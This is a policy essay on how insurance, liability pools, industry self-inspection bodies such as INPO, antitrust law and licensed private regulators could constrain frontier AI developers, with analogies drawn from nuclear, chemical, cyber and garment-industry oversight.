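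An insurer's refusal to provide cover is most powerful when a third party requires insurance. Nearly all major oil ports turn away tankers that have no cover for spills and collisions. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off that cover for ships carrying Iranian crude, and CSIS reports that Iran's oil exports plummeted. Insurers had this much power only because the ports required insurance, and they used it because governments told them to.

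Insurance can also make a company less careful, because somebody else will pay for its mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's checks and conditions outweigh this effect. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the paper also covers cases where insurance failed, including some where insurers charged too little to win customers.

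### From fire insurers to manufacturers

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products, began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau. Weil explains that fire insurers backed it because electricity was new and dangerous and because they paid when buildings burned down. If the laboratory approved a faulty device, the insurers bore the cost.

Manufacturers now pay UL for its tests, much as developers would pay their verifiers. Weil thinks the arrangement still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt. They want the UL mark to be a reliable sign of safety, so manufacturers pay for rigorous tests. This may overestimate shoppers, since few of them know what UL checks. Retailers and insurers that look for the mark probably help keep the tests strict.

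Supporters of licensed AI verifiers often cite UL as a precedent, but a frontier model could harm many people who are not its developer's customers.

Car insurance deals with this problem better. Nearly every US state requires car owners to insure against harm to others, so insurers pay when a driver hits a pedestrian. This gives insurers a reason to care about the safety of pedestrians, who have no say in which cars drivers buy. Insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

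### Weil's case for compulsory insurance

Weil proposes that US law require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Insurers would judge whether a model was safe, so the government would not have to. They could use their own specialists or hire an outside evaluator, who would then answer to a client that loses money if the assessment is wrong.

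Policies would last a year and cover the whole company, so an insurer would not need a new contract for every update. A new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would trigger a fresh assessment. If a developer's systems were hard to evaluate, the insurer would charge more for the uncertainty, giving the developer a reason to be open. Insurers have little history to base these prices on, but Weil points out that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of accidents.

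Compulsory insurance would meet one of the main conditions for leverage, because insurers would control something developers needed. A developer that disliked one insurer's terms could go to a more lenient one, as it could with an auditor. However, the lenient insurer would have to pay claims on any risks it misjudged, which should discourage leniency, though an insurer trying to grow quickly might still take the risk.

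The scheme also depends on courts holding developers responsible for harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state policy report, warns that insurance probably won't work without liability. If victims cannot successfully sue a developer, its insurer has no claims to pay, however dangerous the developer's models are.

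### Why a premium covers only part of the risk

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, which is an expected loss of $100 million a year. If its policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer's expected loss is only $10 million a year, so the premium reflects a tenth of the risk. The table shows how the insurer's interest in safety depends on the policy's limit.

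| Policy limit | Insurer's expected yearly loss | Share of the total risk | Insurer's saving if the developer halves the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $3 million | 3% | $1.5 million |
| $1 billion | $10 million | 10% | $5 million |
| $5 billion | $50 million | 50% | $25 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million | 100% | $50 million |

Actual premiums are higher because they also cover the insurer's overheads and profit. Trout reports that claims typically come to between 40% and 60% of premiums, which suggests a price of about $17 million to $25 million for the $1 billion policy. In the earlier example, a month's delay cost a developer $250 million in sales. Even free insurance would not make up for that, so premiums alone are unlikely to change a release date. An insurer would have to make the delay a condition of cover, and the developer would have to be unable to do without that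 cover.

A developer that might go bankrupt has little reason to buy a larger policy. Suppose it has $5 billion in assets and causes the $10 billion loss. It loses everything whether or not it has a $5 billion policy, because the insurer pays only half of what the victims are owed and the developer must pay the rest. The policy would cost at least $50 million a year and do nothing for the developer in this accident. A $10 billion policy would protect its assets, but it would cost at least $100 million a year to remove an expected loss of $50 million. According to an essay in Noema, once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to prevent an even larger one. Weil therefore wants the law to require cover that developers would not choose to buy.

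A large claim is more likely to bankrupt a small developer than a large one. Trout estimated in 2025 that a single company could buy at most about $20 billion of insurance. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could have paid a claim of that size from their own resources. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have since grown a great deal, might have had to raise money from investors, who could have refused. Smaller AI start-ups probably could not have paid. Trout thinks that competition and overconfidence distort the large developers' decisions more than the prospect of bankruptcy does.

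No private insurer could cover the largest disasters. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and accepts that such extreme risks would barely affect a premium. He proposes requiring insurers to disclose their risk assessments, holding them liable for false ones, and keeping public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out.

Weil also argues that the precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and closer monitoring of AI agents, would make catastrophes less likely. This seems right for failures like the break-in at Hugging Face. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because safeguards that stop a model from helping someone make one might prevent an enormous loss without reducing ordinary claims.

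### What cyber insurers measured and learned

The case against relying on insurance comes largely from cybersecurity. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) traces cyber insurance to a 2002 California law that required companies to report breaches of personal data. People sued when they learned their data had been stolen, and companies bought insurance to cover the lawsuits.

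Officials hoped this market would improve security. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to help the market grow. Insurers were supposed to learn from claims which defences worked, then offer lower premiums to companies that used them. They could also update their requirements every year, much faster than a government could rewrite its rules.

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that cyber insurers mostly did not make companies more careful. Insurers relied on long questionnaires to find out, for example, whether a company encrypted its data or used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. A company could truthfully answer yes even if some of its old accounts lacked the protection. Because insurers could not measure security well, most set premiums by a company's revenue and industry.

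A premium based on revenue doesn't reward a company for reducing its risk. Suppose a developer fully insured against the $10 billion loss could halve the chance of it by spending $20 million a year. The precaution would cut the expected loss by $50 million, but the insurer would keep the whole saving. An uninsured developer that could pay the damages would have more reason to take the precaution.

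Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, explain that insurers did not examine clients more closely because clients and brokers wanted quick assessments, and a demanding insurer could lose business to its competitors. Many insurers did require common protections such as firewalls, encryption and multi-factor authentication, but often without good evidence about which worked best.

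Insurers learned less from claims than they had hoped. Companies kept many attacks secret, and attackers changed their methods as defences improved. Even after a claim, the lawyers insurers supplied sometimes did not want a record of which safeguards had been in place, in case someone used it in court. A surge in ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many premiums. CSIS, summarising a longer study by the same two scholars, adds that insurers may have helped finance further attacks by routinely reimbursing ransoms.

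Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to follow the same pattern, helping companies limit their liability without making their systems much safer. They prefer laws that require audits, tests and incident reports.

Others see more benefit. Tomei and colleagues argue that cyber insurance encourages companies to strengthen their defences, because those with weak security pay more for cover or cannot get it. Tech Policy Press credits insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard in the 2010s. Insurers did ask for it, and it is a useful protection. But the increase in attacks also gave companies reason to adopt it, so its spread does not show how much insurers contributed.

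Trout gives figures on how well cyber insurers priced their policies. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet claims across the US market came to only 32.4% of premiums. Insurers have generally kept claims at a manageable level, apart from a sharp rise in 2020 and 2021 that Trout attributes to the pandemic. But Schwarcz and Wolff report that the ransomware surge began in 2019, and if so, the pandemic cannot explain all of it.

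These figures show that cyber insurance can be a sound business, which Schwarcz and Wolff do not deny. Insurers can make money by charging everyone enough on average and limiting payouts, even if no client becomes safer. Trout acknowledges that the totals are weak evidence of whether insurers priced each client correctly. A better test of whether insurance makes companies safer would compare the number of successful attacks on insured companies and on similar uninsured ones.

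Frontier AI might suit insurers better than cybersecurity did because it has so few potential clients. A cyber policy with a $5 million limit and a 1% chance of a full payout has an expected loss of $50,000, so a $1 million audit would cost far more than it could save. For the $1 billion AI policy, the expected loss is $10 million. A $1 million audit would pay for itself if it led the developer to cut that loss by more than a tenth. But the insurer, like an AI verifier, would depend on a handful of clients.

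Trout proposes a single insurer, preferably a mutual (owned by its policyholders), to cover a few major developers against catastrophes. Developers could not leave for a more lenient insurer, and the insurer could pay for safety research that helps them all. But a mutual would give developers control over their own inspector, so the insurer's independence would depend on its governance rules and on whether each developer feared paying for the others' accidents.

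### The market for AI insurance in 2026

Many insurers have responded to AI by preparing to exclude it from coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced new clauses on generative AI and planned to offer more for small businesses and farms in 2026, according to its *2025 Year in Review* (2026).

Three of the clauses remove cover from business liability policies, according to Verisk's description in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes libel) arising from generative AI. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to policies that cover products and completed work. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from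 the insurance agents' association Big “I”, quotes a definition of generative AI that includes any model that learns from data and can create text, images or code.

Insurers do not have to use the clauses. CSIS cites a report that state regulators approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI. AIG applied for an exclusion but has no current plans to use it. In July 2026 Verisk did not yet know how many insurers were adopting its wording. W.R. Berkley has gone further with an exclusion for management and professional liability policies that covers "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

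These exclusions put more pressure on the companies that use AI than on those that develop it. A hospital without cover for AI mistakes may use a chatbot more cautiously or demand better terms from its supplier. Yet OpenAI's standard business terms generally limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS reports that even large customers have little power to negotiate. An insurer that excludes AI also has no reason to inspect a model or set conditions on its use.

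Some companies sell insurance specifically for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, launched in July 2025 with $15 million in funding and an Anthropic co-founder among its investors, according to Fortune (2025). It wrote AIUC-1, a standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. AIUC tests agents and issues the certificates, while the audit firm Schellman gathers evidence independently. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, obtained insurance this way.

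AIUC resembles the early UL in linking safety tests to insurance, but the resemblance depends on who pays the claims. AIUC can arrange cover of up to $50 million for one client, more than three times its launch funding, so other insurers presumably carry much of the risk. Those insurers have a reason to make sure the tests are strict. AIUC itself could earn more by certifying more clients, unless it shares the losses. Its chief executive lists invented answers, unauthorised actions, data leaks and security flaws among the risks the standard addresses, but these are only part of what could go wrong with a frontier model.

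Frontier developers have larger policies, though still small for their size. Insurance Journal (2025) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, though one person said the true amount was much lower. OpenAI takes in $300 million in a little over two days. It has also considered setting aside investors' money to insure itself. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both explored captives, insurance companies that a firm owns to cover its own risks. A captive may help with accounting, but it gives no outsider a financial reason to inspect the developer. Trout would not let pure captives satisfy an insurance requirement.

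The reports of OpenAI's insurance concern lawsuits and contain no evidence that insurers set conditions on its releases. A policy of this size would give insurers little leverage. If one threatened to cancel it over a launch, OpenAI would risk losing at most $300 million in protection, and only if claims arose. In the earlier example, waiting a month would cost it nearly that much in sales, whether or not claims arose.

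Insurers have good reasons to be cautious about covering AI. Losses have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so the average claim is hard to estimate. Thousands of companies may also rely on the same model. If it fails, many of them could file claims at once, whereas claims for house fires in different cities usually arrive separately. Developers also restrict access to some of their most capable models, which makes those models harder for insurers to assess.

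*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report that AIUC wrote with researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere, argues that AI insurance policies worth billions are possible by 2030 if the industry cooperates. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes highlights the report's finding that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in ordinary policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Insurers could therefore have to pay for AI accidents that they never priced or set conditions for.

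### How nuclear operators share the largest losses

American power companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors in the 1950s because they could not get affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required reactor operators to carry insurance and committed the government to covering losses above that amount. Private insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, so that no single company would face the whole cost of a meltdown. Today, if an accident costs more than the private insurance covers, the operators of all licensed reactors must contribute, whoever caused it. The law also limits their total liability.

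The pool inspects reactor sites and charges more for those it considers riskier. Trout reports that the pool's ratings tend to agree with the findings of the nuclear regulator and with a safety index kept by an industry body. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while an earlier government-commissioned study had estimated once in 20,000 years. In 1992 an analysis of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate.

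Insurers therefore judged the risk of a new and dangerous technology with very little accident data, which counts against Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts about AI. But an accurate price does not prove that reactors became safer. Government inspectors watched the same sites, and no comparison separates the inspectors' influence from the insurance pool's. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 happened while this system was in force. After adjusting for inflation, private insurers have not substantially raised their maximum coverage since 1957. The limit on liability also means that operators do not bear the full cost of the worst accidents.

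Weil suggests a similar arrangement for AI, in which every frontier developer would owe a share of the damages from a catastrophe that one of them caused. Suppose there are five developers, and one causes a $10 billion loss. Its insurer pays $1 billion and the developer pays $5 billion before it runs out of money. The other four then pay $1 billion each, so the victims receive the full $10 billion instead of $6 billion.

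If the chance of this accident is 1% a year, each rival has an expected loss of $10 million a year from another developer's carelessness, which would justify paying for a thorough audit of that developer. The order of payment matters because if all five split the $9 billion left after insurance equally, the developer at fault would pay only $1.8 billion. That is far less than it could afford, so it would have less reason to prevent the accident.

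CSIS doubts that the nuclear approach would transfer easily to AI. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors at known sites under one federal regulator, and an accident at one is easy to identify. A faulty AI model could cause scattered losses at thousands of companies, and a court might struggle to decide which losses came from the model and which from the way a company used it. This is a bigger obstacle to insuring everyone who uses AI than to pooling liability among a few developers. But a pool of developers would still need a rule for deciding whose model caused the harm. It would also need a way to collect from foreign developers whose models Americans can download, whereas a nuclear operator cannot run an American reactor without joining its pool.

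## Can rival developers police one another?

American reactor owners share the cost of large accidents, and they inspect one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), probably the strongest example of an industry policing itself. The chemical industry tried a similar program with much weaker penalties, and participating companies did not cut pollution faster than others. In Bangladesh, clothing brands instead let trade unions take them to arbitration if they broke their safety promises.

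### Why reactor owners formed INPO

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission called for stricter government standards and told the nuclear industry to police itself as well. Two months later, nuclear plant owners created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied the institute as a model for oil companies.

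The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) *Hostages of Each Other*. Before the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear plant owners had mostly kept to themselves. Afterwards, they feared that one more accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against every reactor in the country.

Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, gives a financial explanation. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owners were in effect one another's insurers, which he calls a "suicide pact". The phrase probably overstates the money at stake in 1979, when an owner owed at most $5 million for each of its reactors after an accident elsewhere, compared with about $158 million now. Private insurance covered the claims from Three Mile Island, so the other owners paid nothing. They had more to fear from regulators and voters at the time.

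Nuclear utilities also had nothing to gain from a competitor's accident. Most were regional monopolies, so they could not take the customers of the company that owned Three Mile Island.

### How INPO makes owners listen

About 20 inspectors visit each plant every two years. Some are permanent INPO staff and some work for other utilities, but none work for the company they are inspecting. They spend two weeks there and grade the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

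Once a year, the president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) shows the chief executives of nuclear utilities every site's grade at a private meeting. An executive whose plant gets a 4 must explain it on the spot, and a 5, the worst grade, leads to a shutdown. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that executives must attend and that they press one another on what they have done about problems.

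Poor grades also cost owners money, because their mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, can look at the grades and charges less for better-run sites. An owner that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and could lose its cover. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says that INPO had never needed to suspend a member, but that a suspended company would struggle to get insurance.

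INPO's best-known success came at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant. Starting in December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems, including employees asleep at work, and were not satisfied with the company's response. In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down, and an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs.

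This is good evidence of constraint because the company resisted and paid heavily. But more than two years passed between the first report and the shutdown, and it was the government that closed the plant.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) reports that in the early 1980s the typical reactor produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 it produced over 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also inspecting the plants, and no group of owners stayed outside INPO for comparison.

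The figures also show that safer operation was often more profitable. A reactor running at 91% of capacity sells about 44% more electricity than it would at 63%. An AI developer that delays a launch for a month gets no comparable reward.

INPO's inspections do not catch everything. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid. The public cannot see INPO's grades, although INPO tells the NRC about serious problems. This secrecy may make plant staff more candid, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge whether INPO is too lenient. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has asked whether industry funding compromises INPO.

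The system still works in much the same way. A May 2026 NRC report describes the same five grades, closer monitoring of weak plants and some recommendations that members must follow. If a member refuses, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the company's chief executive or board. New companies may test this arrangement. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive says INPO has had little communication with some new reactor designers, many of whom plan very small reactors.

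### Responsible Care had no iron fist

Chemical companies also had a shared reputation to protect. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls found that most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the main US trade association made all its members join a programme called Responsible Care.

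The programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions. Companies assessed their own progress, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

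King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the result with what they would expect from a plant of that size and type. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. King and Lenox found no evidence that members then improved faster than non-members. In one analysis members improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies.

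In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used records from 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 to try to separate the effect of membership from the kind of company that joins. For example, if Dow joined because its New Jersey plant faced strict local rules, its Louisiana plant would become a member too, though nothing else had changed in Louisiana. From such cases, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to more than three years of that decline.

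The method would make Responsible Care look worse than it was if, for example, Dow moved its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found no average effect on pollution per employee, though some versions of the analysis found increases of 7% to 9%. So the size of the harm is uncertain. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a wider dispute in which some researchers find that voluntary pollution programmes work well, but none of these three analyses of Responsible Care found that it cut members' pollution.

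The programme may have done better on accidents. In separate work, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that it improved members' safety. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, while a steady release of toxic chemicals may do neither. If so, a shared reputation would protect the public best from visible harms.

From 2005, the association required companies to get outside certification instead of vouching for themselves. Both pollution studies end before then, so they cannot show whether certification helped. But as with ISO/IEC 42001, certifiers mainly check a company's management system rather than its results.

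### Bangladesh's garment factories

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, many of whom made clothes for Western brands. Within weeks, H&M, Inditex and other companies signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international union federations. More than 200 companies eventually joined, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories.

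Independent engineers inspected the factories and published their findings and a schedule of repairs. If a factory refused to make the repairs, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it. The brands also had to make sure their suppliers could afford the work. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration and ask a court to enforce the result.

The unions brought two cases in 2016. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly to repair factories.

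The Accord reported that factories had fixed about 85% of the original problems by 2018 and more than 90% by 2020. More than a hundred factories lost the brands' business. Many repairs were years late, and the figures come from the Accord's own inspectors. Still, engineers checked the work, and anyone could look up a factory's record.

The threat of lost orders was probably more important than arbitration in getting factories repaired. Walmart, Gap and other companies, mostly American, objected to the Accord's legal liability and set up a rival scheme that gave unions no right to arbitration. It reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs by 2018. Like the Accord, it published its findings and cut off factories that would not make repairs. However, some factories belonged to both schemes, and competition with the Accord may have kept the rival scheme strict.

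AI developers could copy the arbitration clause by signing their safety policies as contracts with an outside organisation. Under such a contract, Anthropic could not have dropped its original pause commitment without that organisation's consent. But developers would have more to lose than the brands did, because factory owners paid for much of the repair work in Bangladesh, whereas a developer that agreed to a delay would bear the cost itself.

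### Do AI developers share a common fate?

The 2026 testing incidents involved OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but politicians and campaigners have treated them partly as a problem for the whole industry. The White House asked other developers to hire outside auditors too, and supporters of licensed verifiers used the incidents to argue for a law that would also apply to other developers. Anthropic treated OpenAI's failure as a warning and checked its own records.

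Other reactions each singled out one company. Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, but not its competitors, over Grok's sexualised images, and the summer's export controls targeted Anthropic's models. Customers can also distinguish between developers, as they did when OpenAI lost ground to its rivals, although this was reportedly because of a disappointing model rather than the break-in at Hugging Face.

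Developers have less incentive to police a rival if they could win its customers after an accident. Suppose an accident at one developer would cost each of the others $2 billion through new restrictions and public distrust, and inspections would cut the yearly chance of such an accident from 5% to 3%. The inspections would then be worth $40 million a year to each of the other developers. If one of them also expected to win $1.5 billion of business from the developer at fault, its net loss would be $500 million, and the inspections would be worth $10 million a year to it. A developer that expected to win more than $2 billion would profit from the accident.

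A big enough disaster would change this, because governments might restrict every developer, leaving none free to take another's customers. INPO, Responsible Care and the Accord all began after disasters. The break-in at Hugging Face did far less damage than Bhopal or Rana Plaza, and developers may not feel much threatened by each other's failures until something worse happens.

Competitors can still cooperate. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) reports that utilities kept sharing safety information after deregulation made some of them competitors. But by then they had worked together for years and were under pressure from an insurer and a regulator.

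### What competition law allows

US antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. EU law has a similar rule but exempts agreements that bring benefits such as technical progress, give consumers a fair share of those benefits, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave enough of it in place. Under either system, rivals can usually write a safety standard together if the process is open and the requirements are objective.

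Three cases in the US Supreme Court show what can go wrong:

- **Radiant Burners (1961).** The American Gas Association would not approve a company's gas burner, and gas suppliers refused to provide gas for it. The company alleged that its competitors had influenced the tests and that the tests were not objective. The Court let the case go ahead.
- **Hydrolevel (1982).** An engineering society's committee interpreted its boiler code in a letter suggesting that a new safety device was dangerous. An executive of a competing manufacturer helped to arrange the letter, and its sales staff showed it to customers. The Court held the society liable, although it had not approved the scheme or gained from it.
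- **Allied Tube (1988).** Makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against plastic conduit. They won by four votes. The Court upheld the ruling against a steel company, even though the association was a private body whose code many governments adopted.

A developer that sits on an AI safety committee could misuse its position by writing a test that only its own model passes, or by giving an official interpretation that makes a competitor's model seem unsafe.

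Antitrust law makes it harder for developers to agree on a delay than on a test. They can probably publish a test for dangerous capabilities lawfully if each developer decides separately whether to follow it. If they agree that nobody will launch a new model before June, they are directly limiting what customers can buy. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule against competitive bidding, which the society defended by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Developers who said that public safety required them to stop racing would be making a similar argument, though no court appears to have ruled on an AI safety pause.

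Excluding a rival also carries legal risk. Expelling a member may be lawful if the member can manage without the club, but courts are more likely to treat it as an illegal boycott if the club controls something the member needs. The control that gives a private body leverage therefore increases its legal risk. King and Lenox mention antitrust rules as one reason the chemical association had little power to punish its members.

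Browser makers reduce this risk by writing common requirements but deciding separately which certificate authorities to trust. Cloud providers could do the same with AI models by referring to one public safety standard, as long as each decided for itself which models to refuse.

Europe has allowed some agreements between competitors that reduce customers' choice. In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission let manufacturers agree to stop making and importing the least efficient washing machines, because the savings in energy and pollution outweighed the loss of choice. In 2021, however, it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million after they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal requirement. The washing machine decision is the better precedent for an AI safety agreement, but developers would have to show that customers benefited and that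 a weaker restriction would not achieve the same benefits.

US law also offers limited protection for cooperation on safety. A 2004 law reduces the damages a standards organisation may have to pay if it notifies the government of its work, but the law does not protect the companies on the organisation's committees. A 2015 law protected companies that shared information about cyber threats, although Congress let it lapse for several weeks in 2025 before renewing it temporarily. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement. None of these gives developers a general right to agree on release dates.

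The Defense Production Act might go further, because it lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. A government could try to use it to let developers jointly delay dangerous models. Informal encouragement would not protect developers in the same way, since the Supreme Court held oil companies liable for price fixing in 1940 even though officials had known of the scheme.

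Anthropic asked regulators in 2023 to explain which kinds of safety cooperation the law permits. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) notes a narrower White House proposal for a centre through which companies and the government would share information about AI security threats. Sharing warnings is much easier to defend than agreeing on a launch date, and the Frontier Model Forum already does it.

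### RAND's industry consortium

Mitch and colleagues studied seven US systems for enforcing security rules and proposed several ways to protect frontier models from theft and tampering. The ratings in the table are their judgements, since nobody has tried these proposals.

| Model | Who must comply | Strongest penalty | Likelihood of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | Fines, a halt to training or release | High |
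| Federal purchasing rules | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Loss of authorisation | Medium |
| Industry consortium | Developers that choose to join | Loss of certificate, public disclosure | Medium-low |
| Voluntary work with government | Nobody | None | Low |

In the consortium, developers and security experts would write the standards, and government officials would attend without a vote. A developer would register its models, assess itself and then undergo an outside audit. A committee would decide whether to certify it, and a public list would show the result. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to follow the rules and correct any failures by a deadline.

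This arrangement is stronger than the original Responsible Care, which had no outside audits, but it lacks the insurer and regulator that support INPO. A developer that lost its certificate would lose whatever the certificate was worth to customers, $100 million in the earlier example. A developer that left before failing an audit might lose little more than that. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that the consortium would have the weakest incentives of the three systems that enforce standards, and that it might adopt lenient rules to attract members.

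They argue that industry-led systems elsewhere still depend on powers that come from government. This is true of the body that sets reliability rules for the US electricity grid, but less true of their other example, the payment card standard, because card networks impose penalties through contracts. The consortium could get similar leverage if insurers or cloud providers each decided to require its certificate, as the reactor owners' insurer expects its clients to belong to INPO.

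Members would also have to trust the people who inspected them. INPO borrows experts from other utilities, but an AI developer would be reluctant to show its security systems or unreleased models to a rival's engineers. The oil spill commission reported a similar worry about offshore drilling, where companies guard their technology more closely than reactor owners do. Independent auditors would reduce the problem. Keeping developers off the committee that certifies their competitors would also help and make another case like Hydrolevel less likely.

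Security may be the easiest place for developers to start policing one another. A company already wants to stop thieves from copying its models, so a security rule often requires more of something that benefits it. A rule about release dates would cost the company sales, and the consortium's security certificate would not cover decisions about when to release a model.

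## What changes when government lends private bodies its power?

A developer can leave a voluntary consortium when its rules become expensive. A government can remove that option by requiring every developer to have an outside verifier, or give developers a reason to stay by protecting certified ones from lawsuits. It can also stop dangerous models itself and rely on private bodies to tell it when to act. American scholars and legislators have proposed versions of all three approaches for AI.

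### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments make AI companies buy oversight from private regulators. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators work out how to achieve it and apply for licences. Each company must choose a licensed regulator and follow its rules. The government monitors the results and can withdraw a regulator's licence if its clients do badly.

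Hadfield and Clark want to divide the work between government and private regulators according to what each does well. An elected government has the authority to decide how much harm is acceptable, but it writes technical rules slowly and struggles to hire AI specialists. Private regulators can pay specialists more and compete to find better methods. For example, a regulator that could test a model properly in two days instead of two weeks would win clients.

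A company in such a market can still move to a more lenient regulator, so the licence has to keep even the most lenient one strict enough. This is easier for cars than for frontier AI, because car accidents are common enough to compare regulators by their clients' accident rates. Suppose one regulator's clients together have a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and a careless competitor's clients have a 2% chance. After ten years, there is a 74% chance that neither group has caused one, in which case the regulators' records look the same. The government would then have to judge them by near misses and by the quality of their methods, which takes much more expertise than counting accidents.

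### Legal protection in return for a certificate

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system. The government would authorise several competing private bodies, and a developer could ask one to certify that it met a heightened standard of care. Certification would give the developer a safe harbour, meaning legal protection that a company earns by meeting a stated standard. People harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models could no longer sue it, except under civil rights or consumer protection law.

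The private body would oversee the whole company, because developers update their models almost weekly and use some that they never release. It could withdraw a developer's certificate for breaking the rules, and the government could revoke the body's licence for negligence. A developer whose certifier lost its licence would need a new certificate to stay protected, so developers would have some reason to avoid disreputable certifiers. When he wrote the paper, Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which promotes licensed verifiers.

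The value of a private body's protection from lawsuits depends on how much courts would make a developer pay without it. If a developer expects lawsuits over misuse to cost $100 million a year, protection from them would not persuade it to accept a month's delay that costs $250 million in sales. If it expects them to cost $400 million, it would accept the delay, because the protection is worth more than the lost sales. Where courts rarely hold developers responsible for what their users do, the protection is worth little, and a developer can safely leave the body or never join.

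Under a safe harbour, victims would bear losses they could otherwise try to recover from the developer. If a criminal used a certified model to attack a hospital, the hospital could sue only the criminal, who might have no money or be impossible to find. The developer would have less reason to prevent misuse beyond what the private body required, so a scheme with a weak standard could leave the public worse off than no scheme. A safe harbour would also undermine compulsory insurance by removing many of the claims that give insurers a reason to inspect developers.

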